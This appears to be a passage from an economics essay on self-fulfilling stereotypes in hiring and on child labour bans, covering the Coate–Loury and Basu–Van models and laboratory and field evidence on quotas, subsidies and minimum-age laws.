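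The employer has to use judgement only when a worker's result is unclear. The employer breaks even on such a worker if there is a three-quarters chance that they trained. If a share π of the group trained, then 0.6π of the group trained and got an unclear result, and 0.2(1 − π) did not train and got an unclear result. To avoid a loss, the employer needs the first number to be at least three times the second, so π must be at least 1/2.

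If employers are lenient and give the skilled job even to workers with unclear results, training raises a worker's chance of getting it from 20 to 100 per cent. Everyone whose training cost is below 0.8 then trains. That is 80 per cent of workers, more than enough to justify leniency. If employers are strict and give the job only to those who pass, training raises the chance from zero to 40 per cent. Only 40 per cent of workers then train, too few to justify leniency.

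| | Lenient employers | Strict employers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that trains | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that a person with an unclear result has trained | 92% | 67% |
| Share of the group in the skilled job | 84% | 16% |
| Employer's average profit per worker | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Worker's average payoff, after training costs | 0.52 | 0.08 |

Employers can hold a minority to a stricter standard than a majority and still have accurate beliefs about how many workers in each group are qualified. They would be wrong only if they attributed the difference to innate ability. Coate and Loury note that people often make this mistake, but the equilibrium doesn't require it.

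Unlike the lopsided customs on the pavement and in the demand game, the stereotype benefits nobody. Employers earn 0.16 instead of 0.68 from each minority worker, and the majority would lose nothing if the minority did better. This is partly because wages are fixed in the model. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes a later model by Moro and Norman in which the two groups' wages depend on each other and the dominant group may benefit from discrimination, which would give it a reason to resist change.

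The stereotype in the example is also blatantly unfair in Fish and Stark's sense, if we take the ordinary job as the zero point. Minority workers with training costs of 0.4 or more get nothing under the strict standard. If employers were lenient with both groups, every worker would get at least 0.2 and employers would earn more. This alternative is therefore equal and efficient, and everyone involved would accept it.

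But one employer among many cannot bring it about. Workers train before they know which employer they will meet, so one firm's leniency would not affect how many of them train. The firm would only lose money by hiring minority workers whose test results were unclear. A firm that dominated a town could do better by announcing a lenient standard and waiting for more workers to train.

### What a hiring quota does to the standard

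If employers had to treat workers with the same test results the same way, both groups would have the same reason to train and the stereotype would disappear. Coate and Loury set this rule aside because a regulator can rarely see everything an employer relied on. They instead study a quota that requires employers to give the skilled job to the same share of each group.

Fang and Moro recall that US Supreme Court Justice Harry Blackmun hoped in 1978 that such policies would be unnecessary within a decade, and that in 2003 Justice Sandra Day O'Connor expected them to be unnecessary in another 25 years. In the model, whether a quota can be temporary depends on what employers come to believe while it is in force.

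A quota can lead employers to apply equal standards. If they are lenient with everyone, 80 per cent of each group trains, 84 per cent gets the skilled job, and employers have no reason to change anything when the quota ends. But employers can also meet the quota while keeping the stereotype. Suppose 90 per cent of workers belong to the majority, and employers still believe that 40 per cent of the minority has trained. To place 84 per cent of minority workers in the skilled job, they have to accept every minority worker with a pass or an unclear result, plus two-thirds of those who fail.

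An untrained minority worker now gets the skilled job 73 per cent of the time. Training raises that chance by only 27 percentage points, so only 27 per cent of the minority trains. Employers notice this and have to accept even more of those who fail. The share that trains falls to 22 per cent and then settles at 20 per cent, with employers accepting three-quarters of the failures. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. The two groups get the skilled job at equal rates, so the quota is met, but the minority faces a lower standard and half as many of its members train as before the quota.

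Employers choose this course because the minority is small. They lose 3 when they give the skilled job to a minority worker who failed. They could instead narrow the gap by denying the job to majority workers with unclear results, losing about 0.69 each time, but they would have to turn away nine for the same effect. Employers lose less by patronizing whenever the minority makes up less than about 19 per cent of workers.

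Equal standards remain an equilibrium under the quota, but an unstable one. If employers believed that 79 per cent of the minority had trained instead of 80, they would accept a few failures, fewer people would train, and the share would gradually fall to 20 per cent.

With other numbers, the same quota works. Suppose the skilled job is worth only 0.6 more to a worker, and a wrong assignment costs the employer 1.5:

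| | Job worth 1, mistake costs 3 | Job worth 0.6, mistake costs 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share that trains under leniency | 80% | 48% |
| Share that trains under strictness | 40% | 24% |
| Share needed to justify leniency | 50% | 33% |
| Minority's share under the quota, step by step | 40, 27, 22, … 20% | 24, 33, 37, … 48% |
| When the quota ends | Employers become strict again | Employers stay lenient |

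In the second case, the minority's share takes two steps to pass the level that justifies leniency, and the government could then withdraw the quota. Coate and Loury's rough rule is that a quota will remove the stereotype if test results reveal little about training, or if the average worker would find training a poor investment even under the best incentives. The average training cost is 0.5, and the best incentive is 0.8 in the first case and 0.48 in the second, so only the second case meets the rule's second condition. A regulator would need to know a good deal about tests and training costs to apply the rule.

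Minority workers do better than majority workers in the patronizing equilibrium, averaging 0.82 compared with 0.52, because they get the skilled job just as often and spend much less on training. Fang and Moro point out that a quota can only benefit the group it is meant to help when wages are fixed. Employers pay for it, losing 1.72 on the average minority worker, and Coate and Loury assume that employers can't avoid this loss by refusing to deal with the minority. When Moro and Norman let firms set wages, they found that a quota could leave its intended beneficiaries worse off. Even with fixed wages, the minority's gains last only as long as the quota does, and employers' low opinion of the group is accurate while it is in place.

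### Paying employers or paying workers

Instead of a quota, a government could pay minority workers a bonus for getting the skilled job. In the first example, a bonus above 0.25 raises the value of training under the strict standard from 0.4 to more than 0.5, so more than half of minority workers train and employers become lenient. The government can then withdraw the bonus, and 80 per cent of minority workers will still train.

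A subsidy to employers for each minority worker they put in the skilled job can also work, but the amount matters more. If it is a little over a third, employers start accepting unclear results, the minority responds by training, and the subsidy can end. If it is above 3, employers profit from accepting even those who fail, so nobody has a reason to train. Coate and Loury show that in some markets no employer subsidy can remove the stereotype, because employers already apply such a low standard to the majority that lowering it further would discourage training.

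Coate and Loury therefore generally prefer paying workers a bonus to imposing a quota. They make an exception for a group that employers distrust so much that they give none of its members the skilled job, whatever their test results. A bonus has no effect on this group because its members don't expect to receive it, so a quota may be the only way to start.

In both examples, a temporary policy has a permanent effect only if it raises the share of trained workers, and employers' beliefs about that share, above the level at which leniency is profitable without the policy. Otherwise, the policy has to continue indefinitely to maintain its effect.

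### Creating a stereotype in the laboratory

Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, tested whether a temporary hiring subsidy has this effect. They created a stereotype among 268 participants at UC Irvine, in 15 sessions of about an hour each. Each participant played either a firm or a worker throughout, and each worker was either green or purple. In every round, the computer paired firms and workers at random. The worker decided whether to invest in training and the firm, which knew only the worker's colour, decided at the same time whether to hire. When training cost 200 tokens, the payoffs were as follows, with the worker's first:

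| | Firm hires | Firm doesn't hire |
|---|---|---|
| Worker invests | 1600, 1600 | 800, 1200 |
| Worker doesn't invest | 1400, 400 | 1200, 1200 |

The game has two equilibria in which nobody chooses at random. Either the worker invests and the firm hires, or the worker doesn't invest and the firm doesn't hire. Both players prefer the first. If a firm expects a share p of workers to invest, hiring yields an average of 1600p + 400(1 − p) = 400 + 1200p. Not hiring yields 1200, so hiring is at least as good only if p is at least 2/3. Likewise, workers should invest only if they expect firms to hire at least two-thirds of the time.

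A subsidy of 200 for hiring a purple worker raises the firm's average to 600 + 1200p and lowers its threshold to 1/2. A subsidy of 900 raises the average to 1300 + 1200p, which is more than 1200 even if nobody invests.

Each session had four stages. In the first ten rounds, training cost green workers 200 and purple workers 600, which made investing unprofitable for purple workers whatever the firm did. In the next ten, training cost both groups 200. In the third stage, firms received a subsidy for hiring purple workers, and in the last ten rounds they did not. The subsidy was 200 for ten rounds in one treatment (88 participants), 900 for ten rounds in another (84), and 200 for twenty rounds in the third (96). Each treatment had five sessions. Everyone could see the average investment and hiring rates for each colour over all rounds so far.

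| Stage and subsidy treatment | Green workers invest | Purple workers invest | Firms hire green | Firms hire purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal costs: 200 | 90% | 7% | 91% | 14% |
| Unequal costs: 900 | 92% | 14% | 90% | 17% |
| Unequal costs: 200, long | 88% | 5% | 84% | 10% |
| Equal costs: 200 | 86% | 50% | 89% | 52% |
| Equal costs: 900 | 89% | 58% | 90% | 54% |
| Equal costs: 200, long | 83% | 75% | 83% | 63% |
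| During subsidy: 200 | 76% | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| During subsidy: 900 | 78% | 69% | 72% | 86% |
| During subsidy: 200, long | 74% | 88% | 69% | 85% |
| After subsidy: 200 | 80% | 48% | 72% | 42% |
| After subsidy: 900 | 83% | 59% | 78% | 52% |
| After subsidy: 200, long | 80% | 67% | 71% | 63% |

The first stage affected hiring even after costs became equal. Firms hired purple workers much less often than green ones, though both now had exactly the same opportunities. But the stereotype was only partial. Purple workers invested at least half the time in every treatment, and only 8 of the 67 never invested in the equal-cost stage.

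All three subsidies largely removed the disadvantage while they lasted, and the long one led firms to favour purple workers. When the two short subsidies ended, discrimination returned, and firms hired purple workers slightly less often than before the subsidy.

### Why discrimination came back

Dianat and colleagues also paid participants to report their beliefs accurately. In 85 per cent of decisions, people did what was best given the beliefs they reported, so dislike of purple workers doesn't explain the results. Firms' opinions of purple workers improved when training costs became equal and then hardly changed. Those opinions were high enough to make hiring purple workers worthwhile with a subsidy, but often not without one.

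For each pairing with a purple worker during the subsidy, Dianat and colleagues calculated whether the firm's belief would have justified hiring without the subsidy. It would have in 42 per cent of cases with the small short subsidy, 47 per cent with the large short one, and 67 per cent with the long one. Firms hired purple workers at similar rates after the subsidy ended (42, 52 and 63 per cent). So in more than half of cases under the two short subsidies, firms weren't confident enough in purple workers to hire them without the extra money.

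Part of the reason may be that the record participants saw included the first ten rounds, when purple workers had good reason not to invest. Based on the rates in the table, it would have shown an average purple investment rate of about 41 per cent when the small short subsidy ended, 47 per cent for the large one and 64 per cent for the long one, all below the two-thirds that firms needed. Participants expected more investment than the record showed, but it can't have encouraged them. A record of only recent rounds would have shown 65 to 88 per cent, and might have been an easy way to make the subsidy's effects last.

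The large subsidy favoured purple workers about as strongly as the first stage had held them back, and it lasted just as long. But escaping the bad equilibrium is harder than falling into it. Purple workers and firms fall into it once their confidence in each other drops below two-thirds, and to get out they have to bring that confidence back to at least two-thirds. Purple workers also had to trust firms to respond to the subsidy, and 31 per cent of the time they still didn't invest. Firms therefore earned less from hiring a purple worker than a green one, not counting the subsidy.

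Dianat and colleagues conclude that a longer subsidy has somewhat more lasting effects, but the evidence for this is thin. Firms in the long treatment hired purple workers 63 per cent of the time both before and after the subsidy. The gap between green and purple hiring rates shrank from 20 to 8 percentage points only because firms hired fewer green workers. These groups had also discriminated less to begin with, so their purple workers had a smaller disadvantage to overcome. The long subsidy avoided the drop that followed the small short one, and it may have changed more firms' minds, but it didn't leave purple workers better off than before.

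Other experiments seem to have found the opposite. Dianat and colleagues describe one by Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) in which participants played workers and a computer played the firms. A test gave an imperfect indication of who had invested, as in Coate and Loury's model. Workers invested more than the theory predicts. Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013) used a similar design and found that workers invested significantly more after affirmative action ended.

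The results differ because training pays off differently in the games. When training mainly helps a worker pass a test, a guaranteed job makes training pointless, so a quota can discourage it. In Dianat and colleagues' game, a worker certain to be hired gains 200 by training, while one certain to be rejected loses 400. A guaranteed job therefore encourages training, and a patronizing equilibrium can't arise. Which result applies to a real job depends on whether its training pays off mainly in getting hired or in doing the work.

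Dianat and colleagues also cite evidence from outside the laboratory. A study of French grocery stores found that minority workers performed worse under more biased managers, as we would expect if stereotypes were self-fulfilling. Conrad Miller found that some benefits of temporary affirmative action lasted, which he attributes to improvements in employers' hiring practices. Firms in the experiment had no hiring practices to improve, so the results may understate what a temporary policy can achieve.

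### Firms that also have to invest, and workers who post a bond

In a two-sided version of the model by the economists Ashley Craig and Roland Fryer, workers are also unsure whether firms have made the investments that workers need to succeed. Suppose the skilled job is worth 1 at firms with good mentoring and no more than the ordinary job elsewhere. If minority workers expect good mentoring from half of the firms, training is worth only 0.4 to them even under a lenient standard, and only 40 per cent of them train, which is too few to justify that standard. A quota or subsidy would then fail if it changed whom firms accept but not how firms treat those workers afterwards.

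Contracts can remove the employer's risk. Suppose anyone who takes the skilled job posts a bond slightly larger than 1 and loses it if they turn out to be untrained. An untrained worker would turn the job down, because losing the bond would cost more than the job is worth. The employer can then safely offer the job to everyone with an unclear result, whatever their group, so the stereotype no longer affects the decision. Nearly everyone has a reason to train, because a trained worker always gets the job and an untrained one gains nothing from it. The bond requirement can be permanent because nobody loses the bond.

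Arrow's own model comes close to this, since firms in it pay nothing to workers in the skilled job who turn out to be unskilled. Fang and Moro object that no unskilled worker would then take that job. If so, everyone who applies is skilled, and firms have no reason to pay the groups differently.

Workers need savings to post a bond, and members of a disadvantaged group are less likely to have them. A bond also requires an honest way to establish who is untrained, because an employer who keeps the money has an incentive to claim that trained workers are untrained.

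### Equal standards for algorithms

Coate and Loury rejected the rule of equal treatment for equal test results because nobody can inspect an employer's reasoning. Zhu (2025), in *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, argues that this changes when a machine-learning model makes the predictions, since a regulator can audit its output. Zhu proposes a rule called common identity, which works as follows:

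1. The employer trains the model on data that include each person's group, so that it estimates the chance that someone with given characteristics is qualified, separately for each group.
2. For every applicant, the model calculates two estimates, one as if they belonged to the majority and one as if they belonged to the minority, with all other characteristics unchanged.
3. The employer combines the two estimates into one score, using the same weights for every applicant.
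4. The employer chooses a single cut-off and accepts everyone whose score reaches it.

In the three-result example, a majority worker with an unclear result has a 92 per cent chance of being trained, and a minority worker with the same result has a 67 per cent chance. The employer needs at least 75 per cent, so without the rule it accepts only the majority worker. Under the rule, with weights of 90 per cent for the majority and 10 per cent for the minority, both workers get a score of about 90 per cent, and the employer has to accept both or neither.

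The rule works because belonging to a distrusted group lowers all of its members' estimates without changing their order. In both groups, a pass is better than an unclear result, which is better than a fail. Any fixed average of the two estimates keeps this order, so a single cut-off sets the same standard for both groups. Both groups then have the same reason to train and become equally qualified, so employers would apply equal standards even if the regulator withdrew the rule. Zhu proves that, in Coate and Loury's basic model, the equilibria under the rule are exactly the fair equilibria that already existed without it.

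Hiding applicants' group from the model doesn't achieve this, because other characteristics can reveal it. Suppose two applicants have unclear results and differ only in their neighbourhood, which has no bearing on whether they trained. Nine in ten applicants like the first belong to the minority, compared with one in ten like the second. Without their group, the model will score the first at about 69 per cent and the second at about 90 per cent, and the employer will reject the first. In effect, the model weights the two group estimates differently for each applicant. The common identity rule has to use information about groups to keep those weights constant.

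Zhu defines fairness as equal standards rather than equal incentives. An employer who accepted everyone in the majority and no one in the minority would give neither group any incentive to train. Their incentives would be equal, but few people would call that fair. By Zhu's definition, the patronizing equilibrium is also unfair, even though it meets the quota.

The rule doesn't ensure that the fair equilibrium is a good one. An equilibrium in which employers are strict with everybody and 40 per cent of each group trains is also fair, so the rule permits it and could even lead to it. Suppose the employer has to choose one standard while 80 per cent of the advantaged group and 40 per cent of the disadvantaged group are trained. Accepting unclear results earns it 0.36 per advantaged worker and costs it 0.12 per disadvantaged worker. It will be lenient with everyone as long as the disadvantaged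 group makes up less than three-quarters of applicants. Above that share, it will be strict with everyone, and training in the advantaged group will fall to 40 per cent as well.

Other limits concern the data. Zhu's main results assume that the model's estimates are perfect, although small errors do little harm. Real data may under-represent a group, or record who was arrested rather than who committed a crime. A group's test scores may also be lower than those of equally qualified people in other groups. Zhu finds that the rule handles such problems "to a significant extent", but not completely. The rule also can't be applied to a manager who decides by instinct, because nobody can check how that manager would have judged the same applicant from another group.

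### When the stereotype is simply wrong

Employers may also hold a false belief about a group because they have hired too few of its members to learn better. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) models firms that underestimate minority candidates, prefer majority ones, and so never collect the data that would correct their belief. In this case, the best remedy is a temporary policy, such as the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview minority candidates. Once firms have enough information, the policy can end without discrimination returning.

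*Fighting discrimination with reputation* (Lambin and Palikot, 2026) provides field evidence on how much such learning can narrow an earnings gap. It uses data from BlaBlaCar, a French website where drivers sell seats on long trips and passengers can see each driver's name, photo and reviews. Minority drivers with few or no reviews earned 11.6 per cent less than otherwise similar drivers. After about twenty reviews, the gap was small and no longer statistically significant.

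Drivers who collect many reviews may differ from those who don't, so Lambin and Palikot studied a 2018 rail strike that sent many train passengers to the site. Drivers who happened to be on the road during the strike gained reviews faster and earned more afterwards, and the effect was 61 per cent larger for minority drivers.

From a model fitted to these data, they estimate that passengers expected a new minority driver to deliver a ride worth 3.06 out of 5, whereas passengers gave these drivers an average of 4.92 afterwards. Among experienced drivers, the two groups differed by only about a tenth of a grade. Lambin and Palikot then calculated how much less a new minority driver could expect to earn over time than a new majority driver under different conditions:

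| Condition | Gap in expected profit |
|---|---|
| Current beliefs and ratings | €32.7 |
| Passengers start with correct beliefs | €16.9 |
| More informative ratings | €26.0 |
| Less informative ratings | €39.1 |
| Reviews never correct beliefs about the group | €49.1 |

Correct beliefs would therefore close roughly half of the gap. Lambin and Palikot attribute the rest to passengers responding rationally to the small remaining difference in quality. But that difference is based on passengers' grades, and if some passengers mark minority drivers down unfairly, part of the remaining gap is also unjustified.

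New minority drivers on BlaBlaCar worked harder than other newcomers and cut their prices further, whereas low expectations discourage effort in Coate and Loury's model. Each good ride produces a review in the driver's name, and passengers learn most from the reviews of drivers they distrusted. A worker who trains for an employer with a strict standard has no such record to show and may never get the chance to build one. The data also omit anyone who expected so little from passengers that they never offered a ride, and a self-fulfilling stereotype would affect these people most.

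## Banning child labour to move a labour market to higher wages

A low wage can last if it leaves families so poor that more of their members have to look for work, because the extra competition for jobs holds the wage down. Unlike a stereotype, it can last without employers acting on beliefs about a group. In *The Economics of Child Labor*, Basu and Van (1998) describe such a market, where the extra workers are children.

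Basu and Van's two main assumptions are that parents send their children to work only when the family's other income is very low (the luxury axiom) and that adults can do the work that children do (the substitution axiom). To support the first, they point out that children from better-off families seldom work even in very poor countries. They also cite Claudia Goldin's finding, from census data on late nineteenth-century Philadelphia, that the more a father earned, the less likely his children were to work. But in some studies children from wealthier families work more, as can happen when a family owns land that needs tending. Fan (2011) tries to reconcile these studies with the axioms in *The Luxury Axiom, the Wealth Paradox, and Child Labor*.

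### Two wages in the same market

Suppose a market has 100 households, each with one adult and one child. Adults always work and earn a wage of w. A child does half as much work as an adult and earns half as much. A household needs an income of 10 to get by, so parents send their child to work if w is below 10 and keep the child at home otherwise.

If we count a child as half a worker, households supply 100 workers when the wage is 10 or more and 150 when it is lower. Economists call this a backward-bending supply curve, because households offer less labour once the wage rises to 10.

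Now suppose firms want to hire 200 − 8w workers. If no children work, supply equals demand when 200 − 8w = 100, which gives a wage of 12.5. This is above 10, so parents keep their children at home. If all the children work, supply equals demand when 200 − 8w = 150, which gives a wage of 6.25. This is below 10, so parents need their children's earnings. Both wages are therefore equilibria.

Both equilibria are also stable. At a wage of 11, firms want 112 workers and households supply 100, so firms bid the wage up towards 12.5. At a wage of 9, firms want 128 workers and households supply 150, so the wage falls towards 6.25. In a more general version of the model, parents cut their children's hours gradually as the wage rises. This can add an equilibrium between the other two, but it is unstable, so the market would leave it after any small disturbance.

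To compare the two outcomes, we also need to know what employers earn, which is the difference between what workers are worth to them and what they pay in wages. The demand formula implies that the first worker is worth 25 to firms and each further worker a little less.

| | Children work | Children don't work |
|---|---|---|
| Adult wage | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| Income per household | 9.4 | 12.5 |
| Employers' total earnings | 1,406 | 625 |
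| Total output | 2,344 | 1,875 |

Households do better at the high wage, since they have more money and their children don't have to work. Employers do much better at the low wage. Basu and Van point out that both outcomes are Pareto efficient, so choosing between them is a question of distribution. Adding up the money alone would favour child labour, because employers gain 2.5 from the low wage for every 1 that households lose. But that sum leaves out the value of the children's time and treats a unit of profit the same as a unit that a family needs for food.

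In Fish and Stark's terms, the low wage is blatantly unfair to households if we take an income of 10 as the zero point. At the other equilibrium, households have more than 10 and employers still make a profit.

The low wage also depends on who owns the firms. In the model, the owners keep all the profits. If the households owned the firms in equal shares, each would receive another 14 at the low wage, and no parent would need to send a child to work.

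### A ban that becomes unnecessary

No family can bring about the high wage alone. If one family keeps its child at home while the others don't, the wage stays at about 6.25 and the family loses a third of its income. But if the government bans child labour and everyone obeys, households supply 100 workers whatever the wage, and the only equilibrium wage is 12.5. At that wage, no parent wants to send a child to work, so the wage would stay at 12.5 even if the government then repealed the ban.

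Basu and Van call this a benign intervention. The ban changes the game by removing an action, and with it the bad equilibrium. After the repeal, people are playing the original game, but at the other equilibrium. In the laboratory, firms still had a low opinion of purple workers when short hiring subsidies ended, so discrimination came back. A ban on child labour doesn't have to change anyone's opinion, because the higher wage removes the parents' reason for sending children to work. Basu and Van add that a minimum wage could have some of the same effects, much as a wage floor could move all firms at once in Fish and Stark's hiring market.

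The model leaves out the time it takes for wages to rise. Until they do, a family that obeys the ban has to live on 6.25 instead of 9.4.

There is also a reason to keep a ban that no longer seems to have any effect. Suppose a slump reduces demand to 170 − 8w. The wage without child labour would then be 8.75. Because this is below 10, parents would send their children back to work if there were no ban, and the wage would fall to 2.5. When demand recovered, the wage would rise only to 6.25, because all the children would still be working. A ban would prevent this, and even during the slump households would earn 8.75 instead of 3.75.

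### When there is no high wage to move to

Now suppose firms want to hire 300 − 28w workers. With all the children at work, the wage is 150/28, or about 5.4, and a household earns about 8.0. If no children worked, the wage would be 200/28, or about 7.1. This is still below 10, so parents would send their children to work, and there is no equilibrium without child labour. A ban cuts household income from about 8.0 to 7.1. It also has to stay in force indefinitely, because each family would gain by breaking it.

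The ban takes away a third of each household's labour, so the wage has to rise by at least half to make up for the lost income. In the first market the wage doubles, but here households end up worse off because it rises by only a third, as firms cut back sharply on labour when it becomes more expensive. Basu and Van expect something similar in small countries with competitive export industries, where a ban could raise costs and make the industry shrink.

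A ban can also raise household incomes even if the government has to keep enforcing it. If demand is 200 − 12w, banning child labour raises household income from 6.25 to 8.3. This is still below 10, so each family would like to send its own child to work while other families obey the ban.

Before it acts, a government therefore needs to estimate how many workers firms would hire at a wage of 10, the lowest on which a family can manage without its child's earnings. If the number is more than 150, children won't be working anyway. If it is between 100 and 150, both equilibria exist and a ban can move the market to the better one. If it is below 100, only the low-wage equilibrium exists, and the government also needs to know how much a ban would raise wages. Basu and Van suggest that Britain may have passed through all three stages, with only the bad equilibrium in the early nineteenth century,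 both in the middle of the century, and only the good one by the start of the twentieth.

Family size also matters, because in the general version of the model parents withdraw their children completely only if the adult wage is high enough compared with what all their children could earn together. Two children who each do half an adult's work are enough to rule out an equilibrium without child labour. Basu and Van warn that a ban will almost always harm children without families unless it makes separate provision for them.

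Finally, a government needs to know how many employers it can enforce the ban on. Suppose inspectors can reach only some firms in the first market, where a total ban would work. If they reach up to two-thirds of firms, wages and the number of working children stay the same, because adults move to the inspected firms and children to the others. If they reach 70 per cent, the inspected firms compete for adults and raise their wage to about 7.1. The other firms have more children than they need at the old wage of 3.1, so they cut it to 2.1. All the children still work, and household income falls slightly, to 9.2. The adult wage passes 10, and the ban works like a total one, only when inspectors reach more than five-sixths of firms.

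Children who lose one job may also end up in a worse one. In the 1990s, Senator Harkin proposed a US ban on imports made with child labour, and garment makers in Bangladesh began dismissing children before it could become law. Basu and Van quote a newspaper report that some of these children went on to break bricks in the sun or become prostitutes.

### India's 1986 law

India's Child Labor (Prohibition and Regulation) Act of 1986 was a partial ban of this kind. It barred children under 14 from jobs including mining, making matches and rolling cigarettes, but it largely exempted farms and allowed families to employ their own children. Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li studied its effects in *Perverse Consequences of Well-Intentioned Regulation* (2015), using national surveys from 1983, 1987–88 and 1993–94.

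Bharadwaj and colleagues first compared children under 14 with those aged 14 to 17. Child labour was declining in India throughout this period, but it declined less among the younger children, whose chance of working rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to the older group after the ban. This comparison is weak evidence, because India was changing fast and the trends for the two age groups might have diverged without the ban. When they compared only 13- and 14-year-olds, the effect was much smaller and no longer statistically significant.

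The main comparison is between children of the same age whose siblings differ in age. A child with a brother or sister aged 10 to 13 is more likely to live in a family that lost income because of the ban, since siblings of that age are old enough to work but too young to work legally in the listed jobs. Among children aged 10 to 13, having such a sibling raised the chance of working by 0.9 percentage points after the ban, or about 8 per cent of the earlier rate. Among those aged 6 to 9, it raised the chance by 0.4 points, or about a quarter of an earlier rate that was very low. There was no such effect for siblings of other ages, or when the test was repeated with an invented later date for the ban.

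Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that children's wages fell by 7.8 per cent relative to adults'. This figure comes from a small and unusual group, because the surveys recorded wages for only about 4 per cent of those aged 10 to 17 and did not record them for children who worked on family farms.

They explain both results with a later version of Basu's model, in which families have several children and send only as many to work as they need to reach subsistence. Under a ban, employers risk a fine or a bribe to an inspector, so they offer children less. Suppose a family needs 10, the adults earn 6 and each child can earn 2, so two children have to work. If a child's wage falls to 1.5, two children bring the total to only 9, and a third has to work as well. For child labour to rise overall, adults must also be unable to move easily into the jobs that children leave. Otherwise they would replace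 the children in the banned industries while children replaced them elsewhere, and the total would stay the same.

Differences between Indian states fit this explanation. The sibling effect was larger in states where the listed industries employed more people and in states with more inspections, although the inspection figures date from after the surveys. The evidence that families became poorer is less clear. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude from a drop in assets and a slightly poorer diet that the ban left households worse off, but assets fell by only 0.016 of a standard deviation. Another version of the paper, also called *Perverse Consequences of Well Intentioned Regulation*, reports no economically meaningful change in assets or calories, which seems the better description of such small changes.

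The Indian results support Basu and Van's warning about partial bans, but they provide little evidence about what a complete ban would do. Enforcement was weak even in later years. Between 2002 and 2008, inspectors found about 163,000 violations, of which about 8,700 led to convictions.

### Bans with stronger enforcement

Mexico raised its minimum working age from 14 to 15 in 2014 without adding penalties. In 2015 it added prison terms and large fines for employers, as well as rules for hiring anyone under 18. This sequence makes it possible to separate the effect of a higher minimum age from the effect of enforcing it. In *Child Labor Bans, Employment, and School Attendance*, Kozhaya and Martínez Flores (2025) compared children born in the first and second halves of 2000, who were on different sides of the age limit when the 2015 law took effect. The 2014 change had no significant effect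 on child labour, but the 2015 change reduced the younger group's chance of working by 1.2 percentage points, or 16 per cent, and raised their school enrolment by 2.2 points. Older siblings and parents didn't work more to compensate. Inspections and publicity increased at the same time, so the study can't isolate the effect of the penalties.

Brazil raised its minimum working age from 14 to 16 in 1998. Piza, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *The Short- and Longer-Term Effects of a Child Labor Ban*, found that paid work fell by about 35 per cent among the affected urban boys, although the 2022 version of their paper reports no overall effect nationwide. Bargain and Boutin (2019), in *Minimum Age Regulation and Child Labor*, also found no sizeable overall effect in the short run. But according to Kozhaya and Martínez Flores, Bargain and Boutin saw signs of a decline where inspections were common.

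Bolivia did the opposite in 2014 and legalised some work from the age of 10, with the same protections that adults have. In VoxDev's *Reducing child labour* (2025), Lakdawala, Martínez and Vera-Cossio report that children under 14 became nearly 4 percentage points less likely to work, a fall of about 22 per cent. Inspections had more than doubled, and to avoid attention, employers seem to have stopped hiring young children. The decline was greatest near the labour ministry's offices and in places that inspectors could easily see.

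More inspections were associated with more child labour in India and less in Latin America. One possible reason is that a small risk of a fine lowers the wage employers offer children, while a larger risk stops employers from hiring children at all. Families in Mexico may also have depended less on their children's wages than families in India did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that higher fines or stricter enforcement might have made India's ban work.

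### How to tell whether a law has moved the market

Most of these studies compare children just below an age limit with children just above it. This is a good way to find out whether a law keeps the younger children out of work, but a poor way to detect the change that Basu and Van describe. If a ban raised the adult wage to 12.5, parents would take 14-year-olds out of work as well as 13-year-olds. The comparison would show no difference between the two ages, even though the ban had ended child labour.

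Bugni (2012), in *Child labor legislation*, makes a similar criticism of research on the United States between 1880 and 1900, and proposes a method for telling whether a law constrained families or moved the market to an equilibrium in which they obeyed voluntarily. This distinction matters for interpreting studies that find no effect. Kozhaya and Martínez Flores cite a study of 59 low-income countries by Edmonds and Shrestha, who found that minimum-age laws made no difference to how children spent their time. Child labour is still common in many poor countries, so it is much more likely that the laws had little effect than that they worked so well that nobody wanted to break them.

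Bolivia provides a more direct test because it reversed the main parts of its law in 2018. The effect then disappeared, so the law had probably worked by making employers cautious, not by moving the market to a higher wage. The 2024 article reports that the affected boys in Brazil were still less likely to work after they turned 16, but this may be because they had stayed at school longer.

*The Effect of Child Labor Laws on Child Labor*, by Feigenbaum and Russo, provides the strongest historical evidence that bans can matter. Earlier studies of US laws used census samples and got mixed results. Feigenbaum and Russo used the complete census records from 1880 to 1930 and found that the laws caused large reductions in child labour in cities, but not in rural areas. Their results do not show whether the laws would have become unnecessary.

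### Paying families instead

Basu and Van think the best policy is to improve adults' pay and job prospects. Payments to households can also replace a ban. In the first market, paying each household 3.75 would raise its income without child labour from 6.25 to 10. Parents would then keep their children at home, the wage would rise to 12.5, and the payments could stop. They would cost 375 in total, which the government could take from the employers' 1,406.

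The second market is too poor for this. Even if households received everything the economy produced without child labour, each would have only about 8.9. Keeping all the children out of work would take either permanent aid from outside or more productive firms.

Mexico's PROGRESA programme, which began in 1997, paid families if their children attended school, and its results are fairly encouraging. Kozhaya and Martínez Flores report that it substantially raised enrolment but reduced child labour only modestly, perhaps because children can go to school and still work part of the day.

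Free education may do more for the poorest workers than a ban. *The Distributional Consequences of Child Labor Legislation* compares the two policies in an economic model of the United States around 1880. Free education brings gains worth about 3 per cent of consumption, while a ban causes small losses because it takes income from poor families without getting many more children into school. High-wage workers benefit most from a ban and low-wage workers from free education, so the two groups may want different reforms.

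*The Scars of Child Labor* (2026) finds that people who worked at the age of 12 earned less at 26, and argues that less education is one important reason. A ban that cuts a family's income from 8.0 to 7.1 might therefore still benefit the child in the long run, if the family can get through the years in between. Basu and Van set this possibility aside by assuming that parents know what is best for the household.

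Whether a country adopts a ban can depend on its history. *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation* presents a model in which unskilled workers can influence the law. Where child labour is legal, they have large families, depend on their children's wages and oppose a ban. Where it is illegal, they have small families and support the ban because it protects them from competition. Both situations can last because parents can't later reduce or increase their family size to suit a change in the law. A country that would benefit from a ban may therefore have a majority against it.

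### Law as a way of changing expectations

In Basu and Van's model, a ban removes the option of child labour. Kaushik Basu later questioned this way of thinking about law, because a law doesn't by itself change what people can do or what they get for doing it. The usual explanation is that people obey because the police will otherwise punish them, but police officers and judges also need a reason to act on the new law. Basu argues in *The republic of beliefs* that economists have neglected this, which is partly why they find it hard to explain why so many seemingly good laws in developing countries go unenforced.

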